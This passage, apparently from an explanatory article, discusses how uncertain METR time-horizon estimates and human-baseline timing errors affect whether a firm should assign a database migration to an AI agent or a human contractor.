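Without such a theory, a firm might compare an agent's time horizon with the length of the job it needs done, but the horizons of the strongest agents are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so there were too few failures to establish an upper limit. In May, METR warned that its measurements above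 16 hours were unreliable.

METR revised its tests in November. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and according to its full title, those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The new collection includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon measured on work that a program can check is therefore a poor guide to a job that depends on judgment, such as deciding what an undocumented billing rule was for.

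The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is much less uncertain, because the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the firm depends on the horizon itself, and a measured horizon of two hours could actually be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. On the half-life curve, the agent's chance of completing a two-hour job would then be 20% or 74%. The firm should hire the contractor in the first case and use the agent in the second.

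The firm also has to measure its own job on METR's scale. METR times people who are new to a project, so a task that takes the firm's engineers two hours may count as much longer. METR also treats work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If the migration consists of 40 tables that separate people could move without consulting one another, the firm should compare the time for one table with the agent's horizon, then work out the probability that all 40 succeed. If the choices made for one table constrain the next, the whole migration is a single long task.
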